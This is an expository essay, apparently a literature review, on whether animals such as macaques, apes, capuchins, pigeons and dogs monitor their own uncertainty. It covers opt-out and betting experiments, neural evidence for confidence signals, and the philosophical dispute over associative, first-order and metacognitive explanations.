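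The apes chose the safe reward more often when they had not seen the other reward being hidden, when the safe reward was larger, and when success was less likely. When they searched without having seen the hiding, they found the reward 47 percent of the time with two cups, 31 percent with three and 24 percent with four, about what guessing would produce. If the safe reward were worth 40 percent as much as the hidden one, an ape that had not seen the hiding would get more on average by searching when there were two cups and by taking the safe reward when there were three or four. The apes' choices shifted in the directions this reasoning predicts.

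The apes could see the number of cups and the size of the safe reward, so they could respond to both without monitoring their own minds. These two effects do show that apes weigh several factors when deciding whether to take a risk. Only the effect of having seen the hiding depends on what the ape knew, and that effect is harder to interpret. An ape that hadn't seen the hiding may have noticed its ignorance, or it may have had no cup it wanted to reach for.

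Experimenters have also varied the effort needed to get information in the hidden-food task, for example by placing the containers lower, which made them harder to look into. According to Subias and colleagues, apes then looked less often when they already knew where the food was, but went on looking when they didn't. Capuchins looked less often in both cases. A habit of searching until food comes into view would not explain the apes' behavior, because the extra effort should then have reduced looking equally in both cases.

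The results for macaques are less consistent. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, some animals cut back on unnecessary looking when it took more effort, while others looked more when better food was at stake. Only one adjusted to both, and the group as a whole showed no such pattern. Subias and colleagues also describe a task in which rhesus monkeys had to classify a hidden image as a bird, fish, flower or person, and could uncover it gradually. The monkeys uncovered more of the image when they needed more information.

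An experimenter can also vary the amount at risk from one trial to the next. Suppose an animal collects a pellet for each correct answer, loses all its pellets if it makes an error, and can keep them by declining. With n pellets at risk, the animal gains on average by answering only if its chance of being right is above n/(n + 1). The threshold is 50 percent with one pellet at risk, 75 percent with three, and 90 percent with nine. An animal that is 80 percent likely to be right should therefore answer when it could lose one or three pellets and decline when it could lose nine.

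An animal might learn a cruder rule and decline whenever it has collected a lot of pellets, even on easy trials. The payoff rule predicts that it will still answer if it is 99 percent likely to be right, even with nine pellets at risk. So an experimenter would need to examine how difficulty and stakes combine, and not only whether the animal declines more when more is at risk.

Response competition could still explain the result if an animal declined more of the difficult trials at higher stakes but kept answering the easy ones. If larger stakes strengthened the general tendency to decline, that tendency would exceed the primary responses over a wider part of the middle of the scale, while the primary responses would still be stronger on easy trials. The animal could have learned from past losses how readily to decline at each stake. To test whether it instead estimates its chances of success,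 researchers would have to use amounts it had never risked before and look only at its first few choices.

*Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on one choice each, so rewards during the experiment could not have taught them what to do. Each monkey chose where to search after a person appeared to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen the hiding tended to search the correct place. Those whose view had been blocked tended to look first from a central position, where they could check both hiding places. The experiment does not rule out response competition or a general habit of searching, since monkeys search for food throughout their lives.

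### Capuchins that wouldn't decline

Smith's group used a difference between species to argue against associative explanations. In a 2009 study by Beran and others, six capuchin monkeys alternated between two versions of a task that involved judging pixel density. In one version, they could earn a reward by responding "middle" to fields of intermediate density. In the other, they could classify each field as sparse or dense, or decline with an uncertainty response that earned no food. The capuchins used "middle" easily and accurately, but as a group they hardly used the uncertainty response.

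The experimenters then raised the timeout for an error to 90 seconds, more than four times its previous length, and removed the easiest trials so that the capuchins could not easily do well without declining. A correct trial took about 3 seconds, so each error could use up the time for 30 trials. Five of the six still hardly ever declined. The sixth began to decline, but Smith and colleagues thought he might have learned from the repeated alternation that the two responses were interchangeable.

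The capuchins gave up a lot of food by answering the hardest trials. An animal that answers every trial and is right 85 percent of the time spends an average of 3 + 0.15 × 90 = 16.5 seconds on each trial and earns 0.85 of a pellet, so it loses about 4.6 pellets to each 90-second timeout. By the payoff rule, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Near the boundary between sparse and dense, its chance is about 50 percent, and it loses an average of 1.8 pellets each time it answers.

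Smith and colleagues reasoned that the capuchins' "middle" responses showed they were good associative learners. If animals learned the uncertainty response by association, the capuchins should have learned it, especially when there was so much to gain. Since they didn't, Smith and colleagues concluded that the response depends on a different psychological signal, which capuchins barely monitored in this task.

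The weakness of this argument is that the "middle" response earned food and the uncertainty response did not. An associative learner should more easily learn a response that produces a pellet than one that only prevents a timeout. The result might therefore be explained by the difference in rewards alone, rather than by the difference in what the monkey had to monitor.

The longer timeouts were meant to compensate by making it more valuable to decline, but an animal can learn that declining avoids timeouts only if it sometimes declines. In the earlier flat-line example, if the general tendency to decline had a strength of 0.10 instead of 0.22, it would never have been the strongest response, even at the boundary. An animal that always makes its strongest response would then never decline, and so never learn the benefit. A modest difference in the starting strength of one response could therefore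 make one species decline regularly and another not at all, even though both learn by association.

The capuchin study is better evidence against a narrower explanation, that macaques treat the uncertainty response as a label for a third class of stimuli between sparse and dense. Subias and colleagues consider this unlikely because capuchins readily learned a third class but still didn't use the uncertainty response that way. The inference is reasonable, though it assumes the two species would approach the task similarly if they were both only sorting stimuli.

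Later studies have made the contrast less sharp. Subias and colleagues report that capuchins remained reluctant to decline trials in several experiments, but that changing the rewards led them to decline more of the trials they were less likely to get right. Even then, they did not decline often. In an earlier memory task, two capuchins declined more tests after longer delays, and one of them was more accurate on the tests it chose to take. Capuchins have also shown some confidence in answers they had already given. When rewards for a computerized test arrived in a different room, their movements toward that room before any feedback partly reflected whether they had been right, although less precisely than chimpanzees' did.

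Subias and colleagues suggest that tests might underestimate capuchins partly because capuchins have a strong tolerance for risk. A capuchin might know that it is unsure and gamble anyway. But macaques like risk too. *Risky business* (Xu and Kralik, 2014) found that rhesus monkeys consistently preferred a risky reward to a safe one unless the safe one was worth more on average. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) attributes rhesus monkeys' preference for risk to very small stakes, rapid repeated gambles, and payoffs that the monkeys learn from experience. Computerized opt-out tasks usually have all three features, and macaques still opt out in them.

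Risk tolerance could still explain the difference between the species if capuchins keep gambling when the safe choice is worth more on average, as declining was for ambiguous fields with 90-second timeouts. Experimenters could test this by giving both species gambles with known odds and the same kind of timeout, so that neither had to judge its own accuracy. If capuchins still gambled more than the other species, their reluctance to decline would be weak evidence about whether they monitor uncertainty.

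### Pigeons, and what a failure can prove

The objection about rewards applies less to pigeons, because experimenters gave them food directly for declining. Inman and Shettleworth in 1999, and Sutton and Shettleworth in 2008, still found no consistent sign that pigeons declined the tests they were likely to fail. According to Smith and colleagues, Shettleworth's group concluded that pigeons either lack the ability or show it only with great difficulty. Smith's group argued that pigeons would have found and used any associative solution to these tasks, because they are excellent associative learners.

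A pigeon's failure to decline after a long delay shows that the solution was hard for pigeons to find, but not that it was nonassociative. An animal can be good at learning associations and still fail to learn a particular one, because it may not notice the relevant cue or remember it for long enough. The pigeon might have failed to learn about the delay, the strength of its memory, or both.

Pigeons have also done better since 2009. Beran cites a 2012 study by Castro and Wasserman in which pigeons learned to use a response that gave them more information during discrimination tests, and transferred it to new tests. Adams and Santi reported in 2011 that pigeons were more accurate on memory tests for duration when they had chosen to take them. In 2013, Iwasaki, Watanabe and Fujita found that pigeons asked for more hints while learning a sequence than after practicing it.

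The pigeons' successes are a problem for the argument from species differences. If their failures were evidence that the task requires more than association, their successes should be evidence that association may be enough. Someone could reply that the successful pigeons were metacognitive, but then we could no longer assume that good associative learners lack metacognition, and their failures wouldn't show what the task requires. The argument therefore needs independent evidence about which species can monitor their own states.

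Differences in training make comparisons between species even harder. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* explains that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use the uncertainty response strategically, so researchers have mostly tested apes with related but simpler tasks. Subias and colleagues note that in two such studies, when apes had to choose before the memory test, only one orangutan and one gorilla avoided the trials they were likely to fail. Rhesus macaques have done better on these prospective tests, but usually after extensive computerized training, so the results don't establish that macaques monitor their memories better than apes do.

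Even within one species, results can depend on the method, as experiments with dogs show. Eaton and colleagues describe an experiment in which ten dogs could look or sniff through a window to find out which of two boxes held food before pressing a lever. They rarely checked, and did so no more often when they hadn't seen the food being hidden. In a later study with more dogs, they could simply look through a gap in a fence before walking around it to get the food. Those dogs did look more often when they hadn't seen where the food went.

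## Does the opt-out response depend on a separate confidence signal in the brain?

We can't tell from the dogs' behavior alone whether they noticed their own ignorance in both experiments. Neuroscientists have looked for the cause of such decisions by recording from an animal's brain while it makes them, or by disturbing part of the brain to see what changes.

If an intervention changes how an animal declines or bets but not how accurately it performs the task, declining and answering don't rest on exactly the same process. Researchers call this a dissociation. They can also look for one in a language model by using activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations.

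A dissociation between declining and accuracy does not by itself show that the brain has a separate confidence signal. Suppose a drug cut the flat-line animal's constant tendency to decline from 0.22 to 0.10. The animal would stop declining trials and would be just as accurate on forced trials, but the drug would have changed nothing that resembles confidence.

A better measure is how well the animal's bets separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a monkey answers 75 of 100 trials correctly and bets high on 60 of the 100. Before an intervention, 50 of the high bets follow right answers and 10 follow errors. Afterwards the split is 45 and 15, as random betting would produce. The monkey is just as accurate and bets high just as often, but its bets no longer depend on whether it was right. The phi coefficient, a correlation between being right and betting high, falls from 0.24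 to 0. Lowering the flat line or changing the monkey's willingness to take risks wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would also change the number of high bets.

Confusing a monkey while it bets would also impair its bets, whatever they normally depend on. Researchers can address this by testing for a double dissociation, in which disturbing one brain area impairs one kind of bet and disturbing another area impairs a different kind.

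### Neurons that track the chance of being right

In 2008, Adam Kepecs and three colleagues published influential recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a region at the front of the brain that is important for judging rewards. Each rat sniffed a mixture of two odors, went left or right to report which odor was stronger, and waited for a reward. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* describes some neurons in this region as tuned to confidence. While the rat waited, before any feedback, the activity of these neurons varied with the difficulty of the mixture and with whether the rat had chosen correctly. When the rats could give up waiting and start a new trial, they did so more often after choices that were more likely to be wrong.

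Confidence is expected to rise with the strength of the evidence when the animal is right, and to fall as the evidence gets stronger when the animal is wrong. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* also uses this pattern as a test in monkeys. The invented animal from the flat-line example shows the same pattern, which looks like self-assessment, using only its percept. Its confidence can be defined as the distance between the percept and the boundary. That distance averages 1.0 for hard stimuli and 2.1 for easy ones when the animal answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.4 when it answers wrongly. An easy stimulus leads to an error only if noise moves the percept all the way across the boundary, and the noise rarely moves it much further.

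Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen (2009) recorded from neurons in monkeys' lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. A monkey watched flickering dots, judged their overall direction of motion, and reported it by looking at one of two targets. On some trials it could instead look at a third target for a smaller but certain reward. *Metacognition in human decision-making* explains that LIP neurons fire faster as evidence builds for the target they respond to, and more slowly as evidence builds for the other one. *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* reports that the firing rate was between these two levels when the monkeys took the sure reward.

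In later experiments with the same kind of task, opting out closely followed accuracy. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that two monkeys took the sure reward most often when the motion was weak or brief. They were also more accurate when they had turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't available.

A high firing rate therefore went with one answer, a low rate with the other, and an intermediate rate with opting out. The invented animal's percept worked similarly. If the monkey based its decision on these neurons, it didn't need a separate confidence signal. Such an arrangement can also develop without self-monitoring. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes an artificial neural network that learned from rewards to judge the orientation of images, with a similar option of taking a small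 sure reward. The network came to represent its choice and its confidence with a single variable.

Disturbing the evidence behind a choice changes both the choice and the confidence in it, as expected if the two draw on the same evidence. Area MT processes visual motion and supplies LIP with evidence about the dots. *Effects of MT Microstimulation on Choice Certainty* found that electrically stimulating MT changed monkeys' confidence much as a change in the dots would have. Suppressing MT with light also biased choices and confidence together, but only temporarily.

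In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) reanalyzed recordings of 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time from two monkeys and found more detail than the average firing rate reveals. Just before the eye movement, the neurons that favor the chosen target reach about the same average rate whether the motion was strong or weak. But some neurons fire faster after strong motion and others after slow decisions, so a statistical decoder that weighted each neuron separately could predict whether the monkey had chosen correctly. Given one right choice and one wrong one, the decoder scored the right one higher 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 57 percent for a decoder that used only the monkey's eye position.

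So the neurons that form the choice also contain the information needed to judge it, and another brain area could read that information separately. It is unknown whether any area does, because these monkeys never had to report their confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen suggest that the signal might be used for confidence or for predicting reward.

The single variable may also depend partly on how the monkeys had to respond, since one eye movement usually both ends the decision and reports it. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a preprint from September 2026, NaYoung So, Ariel Zylberberg and Michael Shadlen separated these two steps. Their monkeys looked at a neutral target to signal that they had finished deciding, and only later looked at a target that showed their choice. The researchers didn't test confidence, but their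 work suggests that a different way of responding could separate signals that Kiani and Shadlen found together.

### Silencing the pulvinar

Recordings can't show that a neuron's activity causes an animal to decline a trial, but silencing neurons can test this. *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (Komura and colleagues, 2013) reports both kinds of experiment in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, that has close links with visual cortex. Pulvinar neurons responded less strongly on trials where monkeys chose to escape instead of categorizing a visual stimulus. When the experimenters temporarily silenced the pulvinar on one side of the brain, the monkeys escaped more often from stimuli on the opposite side, but they categorized those stimuli as accurately as before.

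This is the weaker kind of dissociation, because the monkeys' overall rate of declining changed. They may have become less willing to respond to anything on the affected side. *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making* (2013) found that monkeys with a silenced pulvinar tended to choose targets on the unaffected side when both sides offered equal rewards, but a larger reward on the affected side reduced this bias. In *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit*, two monkeys also turned away from stimuli on the affected side but could still discriminate colors about as well as before.

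Those two studies measured where monkeys chose to look, not how sure they were, so they don't prove that Komura's monkeys escaped for the same reason. But if silencing the pulvinar weakened both primary responses to stimuli on one side, a constant tendency to escape would more often be stronger than either response. The monkeys would then escape more often on that side without losing confidence, and without losing accuracy if the two responses weakened equally.

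### Two kinds of memory, two places to interfere

*Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, 2017) reports a double dissociation. Two Japanese macaques saw four pictures in sequence and, after a delay, a test picture beside a symbol that meant "not seen". The correct choice was the picture if it had been in the list and the symbol if it had not. The monkey received no feedback before placing a high or low bet on its answer. The bet came a few seconds after the answer, so the two responses could not compete.

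For one monkey, a high bet earned 0.8 milliliters of liquid after a right answer, and no liquid and a 10-second timeout after an error. A low bet earned 0.6 milliliters after a right answer and 0.5 after an error. Counting only the liquid, a high bet earned more on average when the chance of being right was above 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. For the other monkey, the threshold was 44 percent. Guessing between two options would be right 50 percent of the time, so only the timeout gave that monkey a reason to bet low. The experimenters had adjusted the outcomes of the bets during training until each monkey used both bets about equally.

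The experimenters compared brain scans from trials with high and low bets. One area in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, toward the top of the front of the brain, was more active before high bets on the first three pictures in the list. Another, at the front of the supplementary eye field, was more active before high bets on the last picture. They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into one area or the other.

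Silencing the prefrontal area lowered the phi coefficient for the first three pictures. The average fall was about 2.1 times its standard deviation across the nine sessions. Silencing the eye-field area instead lowered phi for the last picture, by about 1.2 standard deviations. Salt water injections had no such effect. The monkeys' ability to recognize the pictures changed by less than 0.3 standard deviations after either muscimol injection, but with nine sessions per area, a loss of up to about one standard deviation could have gone undetected.

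If the drug had only confused the monkeys while they were betting, it should have disrupted bets on every picture. Response time probably doesn't explain the bets either, since the monkeys answered about equally fast before high and low bets. The results suggest that at least two parts of the brain turn the state of a memory into a bet, which is evidence against a single confidence center for every judgment.

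*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) also found that monkeys' confidence in their memories depended on dorsal prefrontal cortex, but not on orbitofrontal cortex, where Kepecs and colleagues had recorded in rats. The tasks and species differ too much for this to contradict the rat results, but it is another reason to doubt that the same region supports confidence judgments in every task and species.

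### A pulse at the moment of judgment

Cai and colleagues (2022) measured confidence by how long a monkey would wait. Two macaques, Neptune and Uranus, were trained to choose either the sharper or the blurrier of two pictures and keep a hand on their choice. They got a reward if they were right and held on long enough, but they didn't know how long that would be, and they could let go to abandon the trial. Waiting was therefore worthwhile only if the answer was likely to be right.

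The experimenters briefly disturbed neurons in area 46d of the dorsal prefrontal cortex with a single magnetic pulse, delivered either 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared or 100 milliseconds after the monkey chose. For comparison, the monkeys also had sham sessions without effective stimulation. The table shows how much the odds of having been right rose with each extra second of waiting, calculated from Cai and colleagues' regression results for each monkey. It leaves out correct trials on which a reward cut the wait short.

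| Time of pulse | Monkey | Sham | Real pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| While judging | Neptune | 16% | 0% |
| While judging | Uranus | 19% | 0% |
| After choosing | Neptune | 16% | 17% |
| After choosing | Uranus | 19% | 25% |

In the sham condition, when Neptune waited ten seconds longer, the odds that he had been right were more than four times as high. After a real pulse during the judgment, his waiting time barely predicted whether he had been right. The pulse didn't reliably change average accuracy, response time or waiting time in either monkey. A lower flat line or a general loss of patience would have shortened the waits, so this dissociation is stronger than the one in the pulvinar.

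The study's main weakness is its measure of accuracy. The task became harder or easier according to the monkey's recent answers, so a monkey that saw less clearly would soon get easier pictures and score about as well as before. Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in difficulty between real and sham pulses, although the p-value for one monkey, Uranus, was .074. With only two monkeys, a small perceptual loss remains possible, but it would have to be very selective to abolish the link between waiting and accuracy while leaving accuracy nearly unchanged.

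After the early pulse, the monkeys also began to wait less when they had been slow to answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the monkeys used response time as a cue once they had lost a better one. The correlation was only −0.195, so response time accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in waiting and was at best a poor substitute.

The timing suggests that area 46d helps to form confidence while the decision is still under way, since a pulse after the choice came too late to affect it. However, *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* found that in people, magnetic pulses over premotor cortex, which prepares movements, changed confidence without changing accuracy, whether they came before or just after the response. After correct answers, people became more confident if the pulse was on the side of the brain that controlled the chosen response, and less confident if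 it was on the other side.

An associative theorist could use that result, because if confidence depends partly on how strongly the brain has prepared a response, it starts to resemble response strength. Disturbing that preparation could then dissociate confidence from accuracy without affecting any process that evaluates the decision.

### A second task at the same time

Smith, Coutinho, Church and Beran (2013) looked for a dissociation without intervening in the brain. They had macaques hold something in memory while doing a discrimination task with an uncertainty response. The memory task impaired the uncertainty responses more than the primary responses. Subias and colleagues cite the study as evidence that cognitive load disrupts monkeys' confidence judgments.

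Smith's group had long argued that declining is a controlled decision rather than a practiced reaction to a stimulus, and their view predicts this result. A learned link between a stimulus and a response should need little working memory, so if declining were just another such link, the memory load should have affected it about as much as it affected the primary responses.

But the animals may have made fewer uncertainty responses because that response was weaker, since it often earns no food. A distracted animal might rely on its strongest habits. A small drop in the flat line, which represents the strength of the uncertainty response, would then remove many of those responses while leaving clear primary responses unchanged. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that declining is as automatic as answering than against response competition.

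### Confidence or expected reward?

The interventions of Miyamoto and Cai provide good evidence that monkeys have a graded internal signal that predicts whether they are right and causes them to bet or wait accordingly. What the signal represents is harder to know. When a correct answer always earns the same reward, the chance of being right and the expected reward rise and fall together. In the earlier behavioral economic model example, both were 0.67 at a percept of 0.5. An area that stored only the learned value would therefore look like one that stored confidence, and silencing either would make the animal's bets less accurate in the same way.

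Miyamoto and colleagues argued that reward could not explain their signals. The reward-related areas they checked became active when the monkeys bet, but during the preceding memory test these areas were no more active before high bets than before low ones. The areas linked to high bets on seen pictures also hardly overlapped with those for unseen pictures, although the rewards were the same for both.

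This is a good argument against a general anticipation of reward, but a weaker one against specific learned values. A monkey might learn that a high bet is rewarded when an early picture still feels familiar, and learn separately that it is rewarded when the last picture is still vivid. These two associations could be stored in different parts of the brain, and muscimol could interrupt either one. The monkeys had five months of training on the betting task to learn them.

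To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary the size of the reward independently of the chance of success. Suppose a monkey is 90 percent likely to earn two drops of juice on one trial and 60 percent likely to earn three drops on another. Both trials are worth 1.8 drops on average. Neurons that represent expected reward should respond equally to both, while neurons that represent confidence should respond more to the first. This test might well show that LIP activity is not a pure confidence signal, since LIP neurons also respond to the value of the targets.

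*Neural mechanisms of confidence propagation in hierarchical partially observable decision-making* (2025) made some progress on this question in people by using a computational model to estimate expected value and decision confidence from their choices during brain scans. Expected value correlated with activity in several regions, including part of the anterior cingulate cortex, while activity in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex rose with confidence. These correlations depend on the model having estimated each quantity correctly.

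The equivalent test in monkeys would vary the rewards and also silence the dorsal prefrontal area. Before the silencing, an experimenter could teach the monkeys that one light means a 90 percent chance of juice and another a 60 percent chance. If the area stores learned reward values in general, silencing it should disrupt bets on the lights as well as bets on memories. If silencing disrupts only the bets on memories, the area's role is more specific to the monkey's own performance, though it may not represent a degree of belief.

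## If conditioning is not the explanation, is it metacognition or only a degree of belief?

A monkey that bets well on its answers has a graded signal that predicts whether it is right. The signal may be a degree of belief about the world, such as a 70 percent chance that a picture was in the list. The monkey may also represent that degree of belief as a state of its own mind, as a person does when thinking "I'm not sure I remember this." Most of the argument about animal metacognition is about this further step, which having a degree of belief doesn't require.

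Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, illustrate the difference with two thoughts about a pair of lines. "The left-hand line is longer" is a first-order thought because it is about the lines. "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" is a higher-order thought because it is about another thought. Someone who holds the first thought with 60 percent confidence could turn down an expensive bet for that reason without ever having the second.

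### A skeptic who needs degrees of belief

In 2008, Peter Carruthers argued that the animal results he reviewed all had first-order explanations, provided that beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Crystal and Foote describe him as distinguishing states directed at the world from states directed at oneself.

Suppose a monkey sees a field of medium density. It believes to degree 0.55 that the field is dense and to degree 0.45 that it is sparse, and it wants to avoid a timeout as much as it wants a pellet. The plan to answer Dense then has a strength of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the plan to answer Sparse has a strength of −0.10. If the field is obviously dense and the degrees of belief are 0.95 and 0.05, the strengths are 0.90 and −0.90.

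If the monkey followed the stronger plan, it would answer Dense on both fields. Carruthers therefore added a gatekeeping mechanism for near ties. Beliefs and desires fluctuate, so the plan that is stronger now may be weaker a second later. When two plans are too close, the mechanism stops the animal from acting on either and makes it look for more information. If the mechanism required a gap of at least 0.5, the monkey would answer on the obvious field, where the gap is 1.8, and hold back on the ambiguous one, where it is 0.2. Natua's wavering near the threshold would fit this account well.

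Smith's group objected that a mechanism that checks whether first-order processes are likely to produce a correct response is already metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams answer this well. The brain's attention system constantly checks unattended sights and memories for relevance, but no one calls that metacognition, because the system assesses what those states are about. Similarly, a mechanism can compare the strengths of two plans without representing either of them as a plan. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, also refuses to equate metacognition with the gatekeeper, although he rejects the idea that metacognition can be separated from consciousness.

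By 2014, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers was relying more on feelings. On this account, a monkey imagines pressing Dense, its knowledge of the task makes success seem unlikely, and pressing Dense then seems worse than declining. Imagining an action takes working memory, which explains why a second memory task disrupted the macaques' uncertainty responses more than their primary responses. The account also covers Hampton's memory tests. The monkey could follow a rule that doesn't refer to memory, such as "take the test only if this picture was on the screen". A memory image would supply the picture, and the monkey would decline when no image came to mind.

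A leading skeptic about animal metacognition attributes degrees of belief to animals. His explanation works only if the monkey can be more or less confident that the field is dense and if that confidence combines with what the monkey wants. If he is right, the experiments fail to show metacognition because degrees of belief are enough to produce the behavior, so rejecting metacognition on these grounds gives no reason to reject degrees of belief.

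But Carruthers assumed graded beliefs to explain the data, and a learned value could replace them in much of the explanation. He prefers beliefs because he agrees with Smith's criticism of associative accounts and thinks the animals decide too flexibly for those accounts to be right. His account also doesn't require degrees of belief to behave like probabilities. A monkey could believe "dense" to degree 0.55 and "sparse" to degree 0.20, which don't add up to 1, and still compare its plans.

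### Who is unsure about the phone?

Smith argued that, at the threshold, an animal has no third kind of sound to attach a response to, just as someone in the shower doesn't hear a maybe-a-phone sound. The person in the shower says "*I* don't know if the phone is ringing", and Smith and colleagues also consider the pronoun important, because it means that the psychology is no longer only about stimuli and responses.

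But the same person could think "that might be the phone" and turn off the water to listen. This thought is about the phone, and it leads to the same behavior. Smith and colleagues may well be right that the threshold state isn't a stimulus in the ordinary sense, but their example doesn't show that the dolphin was uncertain about anything except the tone.

Smith and colleagues also argue that when the tendencies to answer High and Low are equal, something has to break the tie. They take this point from Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider's 1977 research. If a stimulus sometimes calls for one response and sometimes for another, a reflex is not enough, and a slower, controlled process has to set the criteria and keep track of what has worked before. They call this process a cognitive referee. It does nearly the same job as Carruthers's gatekeeper, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether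 that job is enough for metacognition.

Brain scans of people support the claim that a controlled process is involved. Smith and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Paul and others in which people did the sparse-dense task. When people declined trials, they had more activity in a broad network that included prefrontal, cingulate and parietal cortex. They had more activity in visual areas and in two deep structures, the caudate nucleus and nucleus accumbens, when they correctly answered Sparse or Dense. Carruthers can accept these results as evidence of executive processes, which control other processes. He distinguishes these from metarepresentational processes, which represent other processes.

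Smith and colleagues also challenge others to condition a reflex, such as a blink, to a threshold feeling of uncertainty. They predict that no one ever will, though they expect to regret the challenge. Hampton's comparison of private states with lights suggests the opposite. An experimenter could test this by puffing air at an animal's eye after threshold trials in several tasks, then looking for early blinks on the threshold trials of a new task. If the animal blinked early, the prediction would be wrong, but the case for an internal uncertainty signal would be stronger, because the blink would have to be conditioned to something the tasks shared.

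### Opting out and knowing that one is unsure

People who do these tasks say that they declined because they felt uncertain, and Smith's group treats this as a reason to interpret the monkeys' similar curves the same way. Carruthers and Williams consider it weak evidence. People often explain behavior in terms of mental states, including their own after the fact. Someone who declined because the evidence was poor will correctly say "I was unsure", but may have noticed this only when asked. Even a person who noticed at the time may have declined because of the uncertainty and not because of noticing it.

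In 2014 Carruthers proposed testing people who have difficulty representing mental states, which he thought included many people with autism or schizophrenia. He predicted that they would still opt out sensibly but would judge their own uncertainty less accurately. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others ran the test in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults. Each person did an opt-out task modeled on the monkeys' tasks and another task that required verbal confidence judgments about similar material.

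The autistic adults did as well as the others at opting out but worse at judging their confidence. Skill at inferring other people's mental states helped predict the confidence judgments but was unrelated to opting out. Within each group, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated.

The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence. The near-zero correlation is less persuasive than the difference between the groups, because two noisy measures of a single ability can also fail to correlate. Carruthers and Williams also concede that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities, only one of which depends on mindreading. They see little reason to believe this, but other researchers had already argued for it.

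Their evidence from capuchins has a similar limit. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins seldom decline trials because they are less sensitive to risk than macaques. When Beran and others later made capuchins choose among six items instead of two, which cut a guesser's chance of success from 50 to 17 percent, the capuchins began to decline adaptively. This fits an explanation based on risk, but a capuchin that monitored its uncertainty and liked gambling would also have begun to decline.

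Carruthers and Williams also argue from evolution. If monkeys could monitor their own minds, selection should have improved the ability in humans, who depend heavily on learning, yet human metacognition is often inaccurate and develops late. This argument is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about what any particular monkey did.

### Metacognition without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust is the main defender of procedural metacognition, which requires feelings of uncertainty but no concepts of mental states. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), she traces these feelings to how the brain processes a question rather than what the question is about. Following the psychologist Asher Koriat, she lists cues such as how many alternative answers come to mind, how long the first one takes, and how long the whole process lasts.

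An answer feels right when it comes to mind quickly and no other answer competes with it. Speed and lack of competition can serve as cues whether the task involves polygons or tones, so an animal that relied on them could transfer its uncertainty response from one task to another.

People seem to use cues of this kind. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* cites an analysis of 4,089 people from 76 datasets, in which those who hesitated longer reported lower confidence (average correlation −0.24). In the paper's own experiment, three chimpanzees had to touch two pictures in a learned order. They wavered more between the pictures on harder trials, although they nearly always got those trials right. Their wavering therefore reflected competition between responses even when they chose correctly.

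Proust also relies on studies of children. In one, three-year-olds learned pairs of items and could skip questions in a memory test. When they later had to answer every question, they were right more often on those they had accepted than on those they had skipped. In another, children of about the same age rated their confidence by choosing among smiling faces. Their ratings were no higher for items they remembered, but they looked longer at the most confident faces when they had remembered correctly.

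When results for opting out and reporting confidence differ, Carruthers therefore concludes that opting out isn't metacognitive, while Proust concludes that metacognition comes in two forms. More data of this kind won't settle the disagreement. Proust complains that defining metacognition as thought about thought turns a theory into a definition. Carruthers and Williams could make the same complaint about a definition that requires only monitoring and control. They also say that even nonconceptual monitoring has to represent what it monitors. For example, someone who notices a threatening shape in a forest without recognizing it as a bear still perceives the bear.

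Proust's explanation of how feelings of confidence become reliable is the part of her account most relevant to the dispute about reinforcement. She describes learning from internal feedback, in which the brain compares its current confidence with a running average based on earlier confidence and outcomes, and learns from the difference. If the average is 0.6 and confidence in the present answer is 0.8, the difference of +0.2 could act somewhat like a small reward. An animal could then keep learning while an experimenter withheld its food, because deferring external feedback blocks learning from the outside world but would not directly affect learning from internal feedback.

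Associative learning and metacognition are therefore compatible for Proust, since reinforcement can teach an animal which internal cues to trust. An animal that learned its uncertainty responses could still have metacognition in her sense.

Carruthers and Williams have moved slightly toward her view. They explain the search for hidden food by curiosity, which they treat as an attitude toward a question such as "where is the food?" rather than a wish for knowledge. In 2022, they distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses a model of how minds work, from model-free metacognition, which does not. They still found no evidence that animals have even simple versions of model-based metacognition, but they accepted two limited cases of the model-free kind. They accepted that curiosity and failed memory searches involve a representation with the content *unknown*, and that animals decide how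 much mental effort to make by assessing a graded signal of how hard their executive processes are working.

The first case could apply to Hampton's trials without a sample, where a monkey that searched its memory would find nothing. Neither case is a representation of confidence, so the two writers can still explain most of the opting out in first-order terms.

### Does the word explain anything?

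Researchers define metacognition in many ways, but Hampton offers a functional definition with four requirements that anyone can check. The animal must do a primary task that the experimenter can score, and its performance must vary. It must also have a second response that could reflect monitoring or control, such as declining the task. Finally, the experimenter must show that the second response is correlated with performance on the primary task.

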